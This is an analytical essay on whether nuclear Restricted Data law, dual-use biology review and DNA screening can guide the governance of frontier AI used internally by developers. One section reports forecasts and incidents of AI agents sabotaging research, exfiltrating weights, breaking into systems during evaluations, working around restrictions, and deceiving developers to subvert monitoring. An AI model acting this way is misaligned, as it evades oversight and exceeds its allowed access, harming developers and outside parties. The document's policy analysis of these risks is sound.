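# Nuclear Secrecy, Dual-Use Biology and DNA Screening as Precedents for Governing AI Inside the Companies That Build It

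## Internal use of AI models and the case against older precedents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models, sell access to them, and also use them internally. Internal use means use by the staff or automated systems of the company that built the model. It often starts before the public has access to the model, and the company may never release it.

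Some government rules on dangerous technologies apply to knowledge as well as to objects. US law treats nuclear weapons information as classified from the moment somebody creates it. Research funders review biology experiments whose results could help an attacker, and companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders. People disagree about whether these precedents can guide the governance of AI inside the companies that build it. A common objection is that a model is copyable information, so nobody can lock it in a vault like plutonium.

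### What happens inside the companies

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but also requires the system to be doing useful work, which excludes half-built systems. State laws use the broader term "internal use", which also covers an Anthropic engineer working with the same Claude model that customers can buy.

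Anthropic's internal use of AI is the best documented. Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to an October securities filing that Infobae covered that month in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, so the trend is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment around its training runs, according to its November 2026 document *Managing frontier AI risk*.

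A company's internal version of a model can differ considerably from the one it sells. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, for research. An internal system may also be allowed to change experimental code, start training runs or call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers.

Stix and colleagues expected that AI companies might cut back on releases and keep their best systems for internal use, because those systems could do part of the work of AI researchers, the scarcest and most expensive workers these companies have. A model that can do this is worth more than most products, and a company that is ahead can use it to get further ahead. Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models in November 2026, but for a different reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote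 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the pause would last until the company's filters against misuse improve. The motive may not matter much for governance, since either way a model can be in use inside the company while outsiders have no access to it.

### How a model can do harm before release

Most industries test a product's safety just before it goes on sale. This makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, which evaluates AI models, argues that this timing makes less sense for frontier models, because merely possessing one, or using it in-house, can endanger people who are not customers.

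Theft is the simplest route. A thief who copies the model can use it for whatever the company would have refused to allow, and a test scheduled for release day does not prevent this. METR adds that a company can end misuse by customers by withdrawing the model, and misuse by employees by switching off internal access, but neither step removes the risk of theft. After training, the model remains in storage, and someone may steal it even if nobody ever uses it again.

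Employees are another worry because they work with fewer safeguards than customers do. METR doubts that society wants a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. Kwon and Casper describe how someone with the right permissions might redirect an internal system toward a harmful goal, either deliberately or through badly written instructions. METR bases its argument on employees' opportunity to misuse these systems and cites no actual case.

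The model itself is another source of risk. METR listed things that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through software, with little supervision) might do while pursuing a goal its developers never intended: sabotage research, copy its own weights off company hardware, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. This was a forecast when METR published it, but milder events followed in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should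 have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal. These episodes were much less serious than METR's worst cases, but none required a customer's involvement.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two larger dangers. In the first, a company unknowingly hands its research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the system gains access and resources as it helps build later models. In the second, the technology does what its owners want. AI research done by AI speeds up sharply inside a single company, which accumulates power that nobody outside can see, and democratic institutions weaken gradually or suddenly as a result. Better technical safeguards would help with the first danger but do little about the second.

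### Weights and information hazards

A thief would take the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. This is why the objection about copyable information is so strong.

The standard term for dangerous information, "information hazard", comes from philosophy. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as the risk created when true information spreads, or might spread, and could either do harm itself or "enable some agent to cause harm". One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which is dangerous if it reaches someone who can act on it. Bostrom calls this a data hazard because the harm depends on specific details. He distinguishes it from an idea hazard, where a general idea is enough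 for a capable person to work out the rest.

Biosecurity researchers use this vocabulary. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the Meselson Center at the research organization RAND, adopts Bostrom's definition but narrows it to hazards "of concern". It equates these with what the US government calls dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results people could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

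Model weights don't fit Bostrom's definition of an information hazard well, because it covers only true information and a list of numbers doesn't assert anything true or false. They are still closer to his data hazards than to anything else in his scheme, since the exact numbers matter and anyone who gets the file gets the capability. A company's training methods, which METR also names as a target for thieves, look more like ordinary dangerous knowledge.

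### Current rules on internal use

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". They had examined over 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Legislators in three US states have since addressed internal use explicitly.

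California's SB 53 came first, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and a company must publish a report on a model only when it deploys it. Separate, less public duties cover internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law defines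 catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill included internal-use assessments in its public disclosure requirements, but amendments replaced this with the confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

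The law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy agency copied a model and kept it without hurting anyone, the company would not have to report the theft. The rule for deception by the model itself is stricter. A company must report it even when nobody is hurt, provided the model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definitions.

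According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the final version of the act in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's internal-use duties almost word for word, but with some stricter terms. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours and need the state's agreement to depart from quarterly summaries. A large developer must also file a statement identifying itself and its owners before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

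Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first law to mandate independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. The governor signed it in July 2026, and both the audits and the duty to publish a framework begin in 2028. Since the framework must cover internal use, auditors should be able to examine whether the company followed it internally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the signing, gives auditors unredacted documents but lets the company restrict note-taking and require auditors to read the documents on its premises.

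The EU governs general-purpose models through its AI Act and a Code of Practice, which sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the Act. Kwon and Casper report that signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks across a model's whole life, including development, and must report serious incidents even if the model never reaches the market. Applying the Act to a purely internal model takes some legal reasoning, because the Act covers general-purpose models "placed on the market". One of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and most internal tools would meet that test. Yet Kwon and Casper also say that regulators would mainly receive a high-level framework for internal-only systems, because the detailed model reports fall due when a model goes on the market. These two readings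 seem to conflict, since if building a model into an internal tool counts as placing it on the market, the detailed reports should fall due then too. Kwon and Casper call key boundaries of the Act's scope untested.

Their broader complaint is that these laws keep product regulation's assumption that a company finishes developing a product before selling it. They find three gaps.

Neither California's law nor New York's defines "extensively," so companies and regulators can't tell from the statutes when experiments with a new model become regulated use.

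The laws are also written as if a system does not change between assessments. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools daily through February. By March it may be much more capable. But the company writes the criteria for a substantial change, and if no single step meets them, it has nothing to disclose until the next quarterly summary.

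Finally, regulators depend on the companies for nearly everything they know. Users, journalists and rivals can notice problems with a product on the market, but they don't see an internal system. The state laws require summaries but not the underlying test data. From New York's required filings, the state learns which companies exist but not which models they are running. This gap in what regulators know is widest under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, because officials could demand code, training data and weights but would first have to know whom to ask.

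Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. The Illinois audits address part of the complaint about verification. They do less about the other two gaps, because the auditor will check compliance with a framework the company wrote, under a statute that also leaves "extensively" undefined.

Federal commitments are voluntary so far. The White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI, on September 29, 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and their content will largely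 determine how much the Accord covers internal use.

The companies' own rules are in some respects more specific than the law. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review comes at roughly the point that the state laws define only with the word "extensively". Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more capable. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment. It is short, but it applies to the use that most worried Stix and colleagues, a new model helping to build the next one. A company can drop such a rule at any time unless it has written the rule into its published framework. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks and to publish a justification within 30 days of any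 material change.

### Eight claimed differences

Stix and colleagues looked for guidance in the regulation of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals, pesticides, experimental aircraft and research reactors. They found that regulators in these fields commonly require risk evaluations, disclosure of safety-critical information to selected parties, and limits on who inside an organization may have access. They recommend similar measures for AI companies: tests for scheming before internal use begins, tiered access for staff, an internal board to oversee deployment, reports to selected government agencies, and joint emergency plans. METR briefly makes a similar argument, observing that society already demands strong security from pathogen researchers and nuclear developers long before anyone deploys the technology.

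A skeptic can reply that nearly all of these industries deal in physical things. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that effective governance has tended to focus on physical assets, and that the tools for governing nonphysical ones are often necessary but not sufficient. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the standard objections to doing so. Together, critics of the older precedents and writers on internal use claim eight differences between AI models and the hazards that older rules govern.

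1. Models copy at almost no cost. Vermeer contrasts AI's digital end products, weights among them, with fissile material, and Hatz cites a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues for the view that the release of weights creates a risk of spread with no direct nuclear parallel.
2. There is no material or site whose control would contain them. Vermeer holds that the nuclear model will be of limited use unless someone finds a physical asset in AI that governments can monitor as they monitor fissile material.
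3. Private firms make them, whereas states ran the early nuclear programs. Hatz finds this point in Vermeer and in a 2024 paper by Cha, among others.
4. Legal duties usually begin when a company sells or releases a product, so a model that stays in-house can escape them. This is Kwon and Casper's diagnosis of AI law.
5. Models are general-purpose, while a nuclear weapon is a narrow kind of military device. Hatz attributes the objection to Kaushik, to Klyman and Piliero, and to Sepasspour.
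6. Nobody can define in advance which models are dangerous. Vermeer supports a weaker version, that catastrophic AI scenarios lack the detail and rigor of nuclear ones, and Hatz reports that critics also point to disagreement about the risks.
7. The developer's own use is both the hazard and the source of profit. Stix and colleagues argue this about automating AI research, which they see both as a path to loss of control and as a way for a company to pull ahead of its competitors. Kwon and Casper see powerful economic incentives behind high-stakes internal uses more widely, including the analysis of users' behavior.
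8. Models can act by themselves, which a blueprint or a genetic sequence cannot. METR and Stix and colleagues both build their worst cases on this, and all three state laws count a model "evading the control" of its developer among the sources of catastrophic risk.

None of these authors holds all eight, and only some of the eight describe software itself. Legislators chose to attach legal duties to a model's release, and they could choose differently. The industry is privately owned now, but a government project could change that.

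The counterargument is that regimes for controlling dangerous information, rather than dangerous materials, have already faced several of these conditions. A pathogen's genome can be copied as easily as any other file. Under the statute's terms, a private citizen with no government contract can create Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information. The companies that screen DNA orders are private and make their money selling the DNA they screen. And in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which long predate frontier AI, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

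An older regime could have faced cheap copying for decades and failed every time to control it. The objection would then be wrong that the problem is new but right about the prospects for control. Hatz's review suggests that such a failure would still be useful to study, because one thing researchers take from nuclear history is a list of what not to try.

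## US law that classifies nuclear weapons information from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the first US statute to create a program for restricting the spread of information. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter in a reference work on security classification, the only other such statute was its 1954 replacement. The 1946 Act transferred control of atomic energy from the Army, which had run the wartime Manhattan Project, to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission took over both the bomb factories and the secrets. The Department of Energy now holds the Commission's power over nuclear secrets.

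*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, traces the bill's history from the first draft, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945. A section of that draft called "Dissemination of Information" let basic science circulate freely and allowed limits only on the techniques for applying it. After news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, McMahon's committee gave up trying to separate science from technique, renamed the section "Control of Information", and put nearly everything about atomic energy into a new legal category, Restricted Data.

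### What the category covers

Under the 1954 Act, which is still in force, Restricted Data means all data concerning:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes information that the government has declassified or moved to another category under section 142 of the Act. The 1946 version was nearly the same but did not mention weapon design.

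Neither Act contains the words "born secret" or "born classified". The idea comes from the definition, which covers information because of its subject. No official has to act to classify the information, and it stays in the category until the government removes it. Quist goes further and argues that the government has no power to make something Restricted Data, only to release it. The definition also has no exception for private work. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of a citizen who thinks up a bomb design and scribbles it on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim.

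Unlike Restricted Data, most classified information in the United States becomes classified only when an authorized official decides that it meets criteria set by a president's executive order. The information must also be "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the government, so an engineer with no government ties who invents a better radar is outside this system. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 does let the government freeze a private inventor's patent application if the head of an agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, but that takes both an application and a decision. Information can be Restricted Data without either. Ordinary secrets can also lose their protection automatically on a set date, but the Energy Department's rules forbid this for documents containing Restricted Data.

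Those rules have made classification a little less automatic than it is under the statute. Under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". The director considers whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help another country or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit public debate or the economy. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify it. Quist doubted that the Act permitted an earlier version of this rule, because Congress had already classified the information.

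Unusually, the law makes information secret before anyone has assessed it. Government lawyers defended this in 1979 on the ground that sensitive information might otherwise get out before anyone had time to judge its importance. That is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about how dangerous a discovery is, but it works only because Congress could name the subjects in three lines. A rule that presumed every new result in computer science to be secret would be very different.

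### Access, handling and penalties

A person who wants to see Restricted Data must get a security clearance. Section 145 of the Act requires a background investigation before the Commission's employees, contractors or licensees get access. A full "Q" clearance makes its holder eligible to see any classified nuclear information. After 1954 the Commission added a cheaper "L" clearance, limited to information at the lowest classification level, Confidential.

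Someone with a clearance may see classified information only if they need it for a particular job. The Manhattan Project enforced this "need to know" rule so strictly that some of its scientists complained it slowed them down. Quist found that civilian scientists running a government research body had adopted the rule before the Army did, in 1940, largely to convince the military that academics could keep secrets.

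Documents carry one of three classification levels, based on the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Top Secret is for exceptionally grave damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Confidential for "undue risk". Trained staff assign the markings by looking up each topic in a classification guide. They can declassify a document only if the department has delegated that power to them. Anyone with access who writes something that might contain Restricted Data must submit it for review before making it public.

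Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an unauthorized disclosure doesn't automatically declassify information, although a sufficiently credible one can prompt the Department of Energy to consider declassifying it. A "no comment" rule also bars people with access from confirming that what looks like Restricted Data in a newspaper is classified or accurate, because their answer could help readers tell which details are correct.

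Penalties depend heavily on intent. Under the Act as passed in 1954, a person who disclosed Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Acquiring or tampering with the data for the same purposes carried the same maximum. A separate offense covers disclosing it with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the country. An insider who knowingly passed Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, but with no such purpose, faced a $2,500 fine. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction to prevent a violation.

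The information has its legal status from the start, but the main prohibitions apply when somebody passes it on, and none of these offenses consists of creating it. Quist notes that the Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data, only to communicate it to people who aren't authorized to receive it. Energy Department witnesses told Congress in 1980 that the statute did not prohibit mere possession either.

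Section 151 required anyone who made an invention or discovery useful in atomic energy to report it to the Commission, or apply for a patent, within 90 days. Congress wanted the Commission to stay "fully and currently aware" of the technology. Kwon and Casper complain that under AI law, officials depend on companies to learn what exists. That complaint applies less to a statute with a duty like this, at least on paper. The Commission would still have had trouble finding inventors who didn't know about the duty or ignored it.

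### Declassification and the opening to industry

The category was so broad that the system could work only if the government kept removing information from it. The Commission took over hundreds of thousands of wartime documents in January 1947 but did not release a substantial amount for more than a year. In August 1948 it removed mathematics, instruments, and any physical or biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements from the category. Researchers still could not work openly on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

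Section 142 of the 1954 Act changed the test for declassifying information. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could declassify only what it could publish without "adversely affecting the common defense and security". Read literally, that test barred publication if it would cause any harm. The new test was whether publication posed an "undue risk", so officials could accept some danger if the benefits justified it. Congress also told the Commission to review Restricted Data continuously. Today the Department of Energy must review its classification guides at least every five years.

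The Defense Department must agree to decisions about information on how the military uses nuclear weapons, and the president settles disputes. The Energy and Defense Departments can also move such information into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still classified, but it is protected like ordinary military secrets, so soldiers don't need a special nuclear clearance to see it.

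Officials declassify facts as well as documents, and the facts matter more. Releasing one piece of information can open large numbers of documents, in whole or in part, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions*, a list that begins in 1946. This makes mistakes hard to fix. For decades officials thought the Act barred them from reclassifying Restricted Data once they had released it. By the early 1980s the government regretted some of its releases, and in 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict certain unclassified information, including some declassified weapon design data. A 1998 regulation went further by letting the department classify new findings in a declassified field if they had not already spread widely.

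Companies were the main reason for the 1954 changes. Before then, private firms had access to Restricted Data mostly as contractors on defense work, and their contracts bound them to the Commission's security rules. From 1951, the Commission also let some firms join reactor study groups. By 1953 industry wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted private investment and cooperation with allies. The 1954 Act added "industrial progress" to the reasons for sharing technical information.

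The Act did not create a procedure for commercial access, so the Commission made one. Under the Access Permit Program, which began in April 1955, a company could apply to see Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy for its own business, provided it followed the government's classification and security rules. A company no longer had to be working for the government to see this information.

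Critics thought the change was too small. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar committee on atomic energy, had told Congress in 1953 that atomic information should be "born free" unless it concerned weapons or the Commission had positive reasons for secrecy. An expert panel made a similar recommendation in 1956. A bill from the time would have declassified each item after three years unless officials renewed its classification, but Congress left that provision out of the final Act. The patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon complained in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification division knew for certain what was still secret, so outsiders did not dare publish original ideas.

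The Commission replied to the panel that it had already removed whole subjects from the category, and that new information in those subjects was not born classified. Congress never narrowed the definition, but officials eventually relaxed the system by removing much of the information it covered. Under the current rules, information about civilian power reactors is presumed unclassified, with an exception for uranium enrichment technology.

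### Did Congress mean to cover private work?

Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, wrote a study of whether the law covers privately funded work, which the House Committee on Government Operations printed with its 1980 report. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Atomic Energy Commission there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, whoever paid for it. He admitted that applying the law to private work was difficult and suggested an amendment to remove doubt. The Commission passed his letter to Congress, which took no action.

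The Commission did not have to settle whether private research could create Restricted Data as long as every company with such data had got it through a contract or a permit. In 1960 several American firms became interested in gas centrifuges, a method of enriching uranium that might work in small, easily hidden plants. European companies had done much of the recent research, so an American firm might develop the technology without ever asking for government secrets. The Commission extended its permit rules to centrifuge work "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired", but avoided saying outright that private research could create Restricted Data.

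In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff drafted a regulation, known as Part 26, that would require private owners of Restricted Data to get a permit before sharing their own work. The commissioners approved a version in March 1965, on condition that the staff discuss its legal basis with the Justice Department. Wayne Barrett of the department's Office of Legal Counsel reviewed it.

Barrett thought that controlling private ideas was such a drastic step that Congress would have authorized it explicitly. He then went through the sections the Commission relied on. In his reading, Section 141, on controlling Restricted Data, was a statement of policy and gave nobody any power. Section 145 dealt with contractors and licensees, which implied that the Commission could not control people who were neither. Another section authorized rules to protect data that people received through activities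 under the Act, but a private inventor had not received anything. The criminal provisions seemed to him aimed at treason and conspiracy.

Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit". He replied, mostly on historical grounds, that the Congress of 1946 had been desperate to protect the secret of the bomb and that its words should be read with that in mind. Some of the testimony supports him. The Secretary of War had warned McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop private persons from passing on militarily valuable information they had discovered themselves. If the senators were trying to close that gap, a definition covering "all data" was a natural way to do it. But they could also have been thinking of former project workers, and nobody seems to have asked about an inventor with no connection to the government.

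Justice Department officials accepted the regulation in 1966, provided the Commission removed the references to criminal penalties. Public comments were unfavorable. The New York City Bar Association observed that private data was never mentioned in the reports and hearings on either Act, because important private research had begun only after 1954. It called the definition "fragile support" for such a large restriction on individuals and thought the regulation unconstitutional. The staff rewrote the text twice more, but the commissioners were still unconvinced in January 1969. They sent the legal questions to outside experts and never issued Part 26.

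The problem returned within months with KMS Industries, a Michigan company studying how to produce fusion with lasers. The physics had possible uses in thermonuclear weapons. The Commission returned to its 1950s practice of negotiating contracts under which no money changed hands, which gave it a legal basis for controlling what the other party disclosed. Unlike the orders governments usually issue, these contracts required the other party's agreement. The Commission's own lawyers had earlier called it "very unorthodox" to require private individuals to sign them.

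The House committee began its inquiry after the government went to court in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It withheld judgment because crucial documents from that case had not arrived. The Energy Department told the committee that the born-classified concept was still vital. Representative Paul McCloskey, in additional views, proposed exempting lawfully published information and punishing private citizens only if they specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

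The broad reading fits the words of the Act better than Barrett allowed, since "all data" is hard to limit to government data. He had a stronger case for doubting that Congress ever considered the issue. For most of its existence, the Commission asserted the power in principle but arranged matters so that it rarely had to rely on it.

### Laser enrichment: a private secret

The Energy Department has had a formal procedure for classifying privately generated Restricted Data since 1998. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make the decision, personally and in writing, and the department must announce it publicly. The department first used the procedure for a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

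Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors use. Most reactors need fuel enriched to up to about 5%, and weapons need far more. Any efficient enrichment method therefore has commercial value but could also be used to make material for a bomb, and it falls under the second part of the definition, the production of special nuclear material.

Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve invented the SILEX uranium enrichment process at Silex Systems in Sydney, according to the company's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) dates the company's work from 1992. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and further develop the process. The department issued its decision on June 19, 2001, and published it a week later. The notice covers "certain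 elements" of the process but does not indicate which ones.

It is hard to say when the duty of secrecy began. On a strict reading of the Act, the sensitive parts were Restricted Data as soon as someone in Sydney worked them out, but that would have had little practical effect on an Australian company working in Australia. The obligations that applied in practice came from agreements between the US and Australian governments, which signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000 to make commercial use in the United States possible. *Output B Bilateral Safeguards*, from Australia's nuclear safeguards office (ASNO), reports that security arrangements for transferring classified SILEX technology were in place by September 2000. A joint classification guide followed in May 2001. Rules for handling the secret were therefore in place about nine months before the Secretary's decision became public.

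Silex and its American partner had to protect the technology to an equivalent standard in both countries, follow set procedures for moving it between them, and use it only for agreed purposes. Oversight has continued, and ASNO's *Output 1.2* records an inspection of Silex's development work in May 2022. NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing* shows that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to approve research at a site in North Carolina in 2008, before the developer applied for a license for a full commercial plant in 2009.

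The owners did not fight the classification, and an Energy Department official described the process to Secrecy News as "non-adversarial". They had reason to cooperate because they wanted to sell enrichment in the American market, which they could hardly do against the government's wishes. The business continued after classification. Silex now owns 51% of the company developing the technology, and that company is still working toward a plant in Kentucky.

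Other companies fared worse. In the 1960s the Commission asked four firms to which it had earlier given access permits to stop their private centrifuge research, and Quist records that they complied. SILEX was also not the first private invention that the government treated as secret. Secrecy News had reported that it was, but issued a correction after the current head and a former head of the classification office pointed to another laser enrichment technology and to the KMS work. The current head also mentioned a 1972 notice that told "any person" working on isotope separation to contact the Commission once a method had been demonstrated. Regulators were trying to find private secrets while the inventor might still be the only person who knew about them.

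### When an AI model produces the information

The definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on who or what produces the data. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton University analysis, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data. They think this is true even if the model pieced the answer together from public sources, because the government argued successfully in the *Progressive* case that a new combination of published facts could be secret. If officials suspected that a model had done this, they could subpoena its developer.

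The Energy Department's rules give this reading some support. They apply to any person who "generates information that has the potential to be" Restricted Data, and "person" includes a corporation but not a model. Zhang and Henderson write loosely of a model being liable, but a prosecutor would have to show that a company or an individual communicated the information, either with the necessary intent or with reason to believe it would be used to injure the country. They suggest that a developer's own public warnings about nuclear risk could establish that reason to believe. This argument seems weak, because a general warning about future models doesn't show that the company knew what one model told one user. Treating such warnings as evidence of guilt would also discourage companies from giving them.

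Their argument about weights is more novel. If someone can retrieve nuclear secrets from a model whose weights are public, the weights, or some part of them, may have been Restricted Data from the moment training encoded the information. For a model that stays on the company's servers behind effective filters, they think perhaps only the outputs would count. It is hard to see why a filter should affect the legal status of the weights, since the Act classifies information by its subject, and a filter changes who can get the information but leaves it in the file. The filter could matter a great deal, though, to whether the company has *communicated* anything.

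A model could therefore create Restricted Data during internal use, long before its release. If a "helpful-only" research version gave a correct weapon design to an engineer without a clearance, the engineer would be an unauthorized recipient, just as a customer would be. If an automated system produced the design and stored it unread, the company might have created and possessed a secret without communicating it to anyone. No court has ruled on either situation.

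Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set thresholds for when a model raises these questions and to tell developers how to test for them. Large companies can talk to officials privately, but smaller ones may not know whom to call. States may be unable to fill the gap because the federal Act could override their rules on nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson are also unsure that secrecy is the right tool. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. They suggest that if ordinary users could get the same help from a model, it might be better to focus on later steps toward a weapon.

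A private company can't easily test a model for nuclear knowledge, because its staff can ask dangerous questions but need an expert to tell them whether the answers are right. Those experts hold clearances and can't share what they know with uncleared staff. The "no comment" rule stops them even from confirming that a published detail is accurate. If the company's testers get a correct design out of the model, they may have produced Restricted Data without being able to recognize it.

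Anthropic has said that a private company can't easily evaluate nuclear risks from AI alone because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive. It therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, which began assessing Anthropic's models for these risks in 2024. In August 2025 the company announced, in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, that the two had built a classifier, an AI system that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and benign. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, and Anthropic was already running it on Claude's traffic.

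The classifier is narrower than the Act. It can flag a worrying conversation, but the Energy Department still has to decide whether an answer is Restricted Data. The classifier also works only on the traffic it monitors, so to catch what its staff and automated systems produce, a company would also have to run it on its internal models.

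## What nuclear secrecy achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. One possible reason the number stayed so low is the controls on information that began in wartime and continued under the Atomic Energy Act. Other possible reasons include the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium, and the decision of many governments that could probably build a bomb not to do so. These explanations are hard to separate because most countries faced secrecy, scarce material and political pressure at the same time. The best evidence comes from cases where secrecy clearly held or failed.

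### The papers physicists withheld

Secrecy about nuclear fission began as a private arrangement among scientists. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in Berlin in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms, and laboratories in other countries soon confirmed it. Many physicists realized that a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began urging colleagues to hold back their results so that Nazi Germany could not use them.

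Under the compromise Quist describes, scientists would submit their papers as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but ask the journal to delay publication. The editors of the major journals agreed, as did most of the American and British physicists in the field. But communication with Frédéric Joliot's group in France was poor and some Americans were unconvinced, so the plan did not take effect in 1939.

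The government did not want to censor fission research itself. At a meeting of its uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary, which some had already done. That June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. It sent sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers, and the journals would eventually print them with their original dates. No law required any of this, and the United States was not yet at war.

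One of the withheld papers reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Many reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and the measurement indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well. The Americans built their reactor program around graphite. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Another withheld paper, by L. A. Turner of Princeton, was about making plutonium in a reactor. It might have led German scientists to an easier source of bomb material than enriched uranium.

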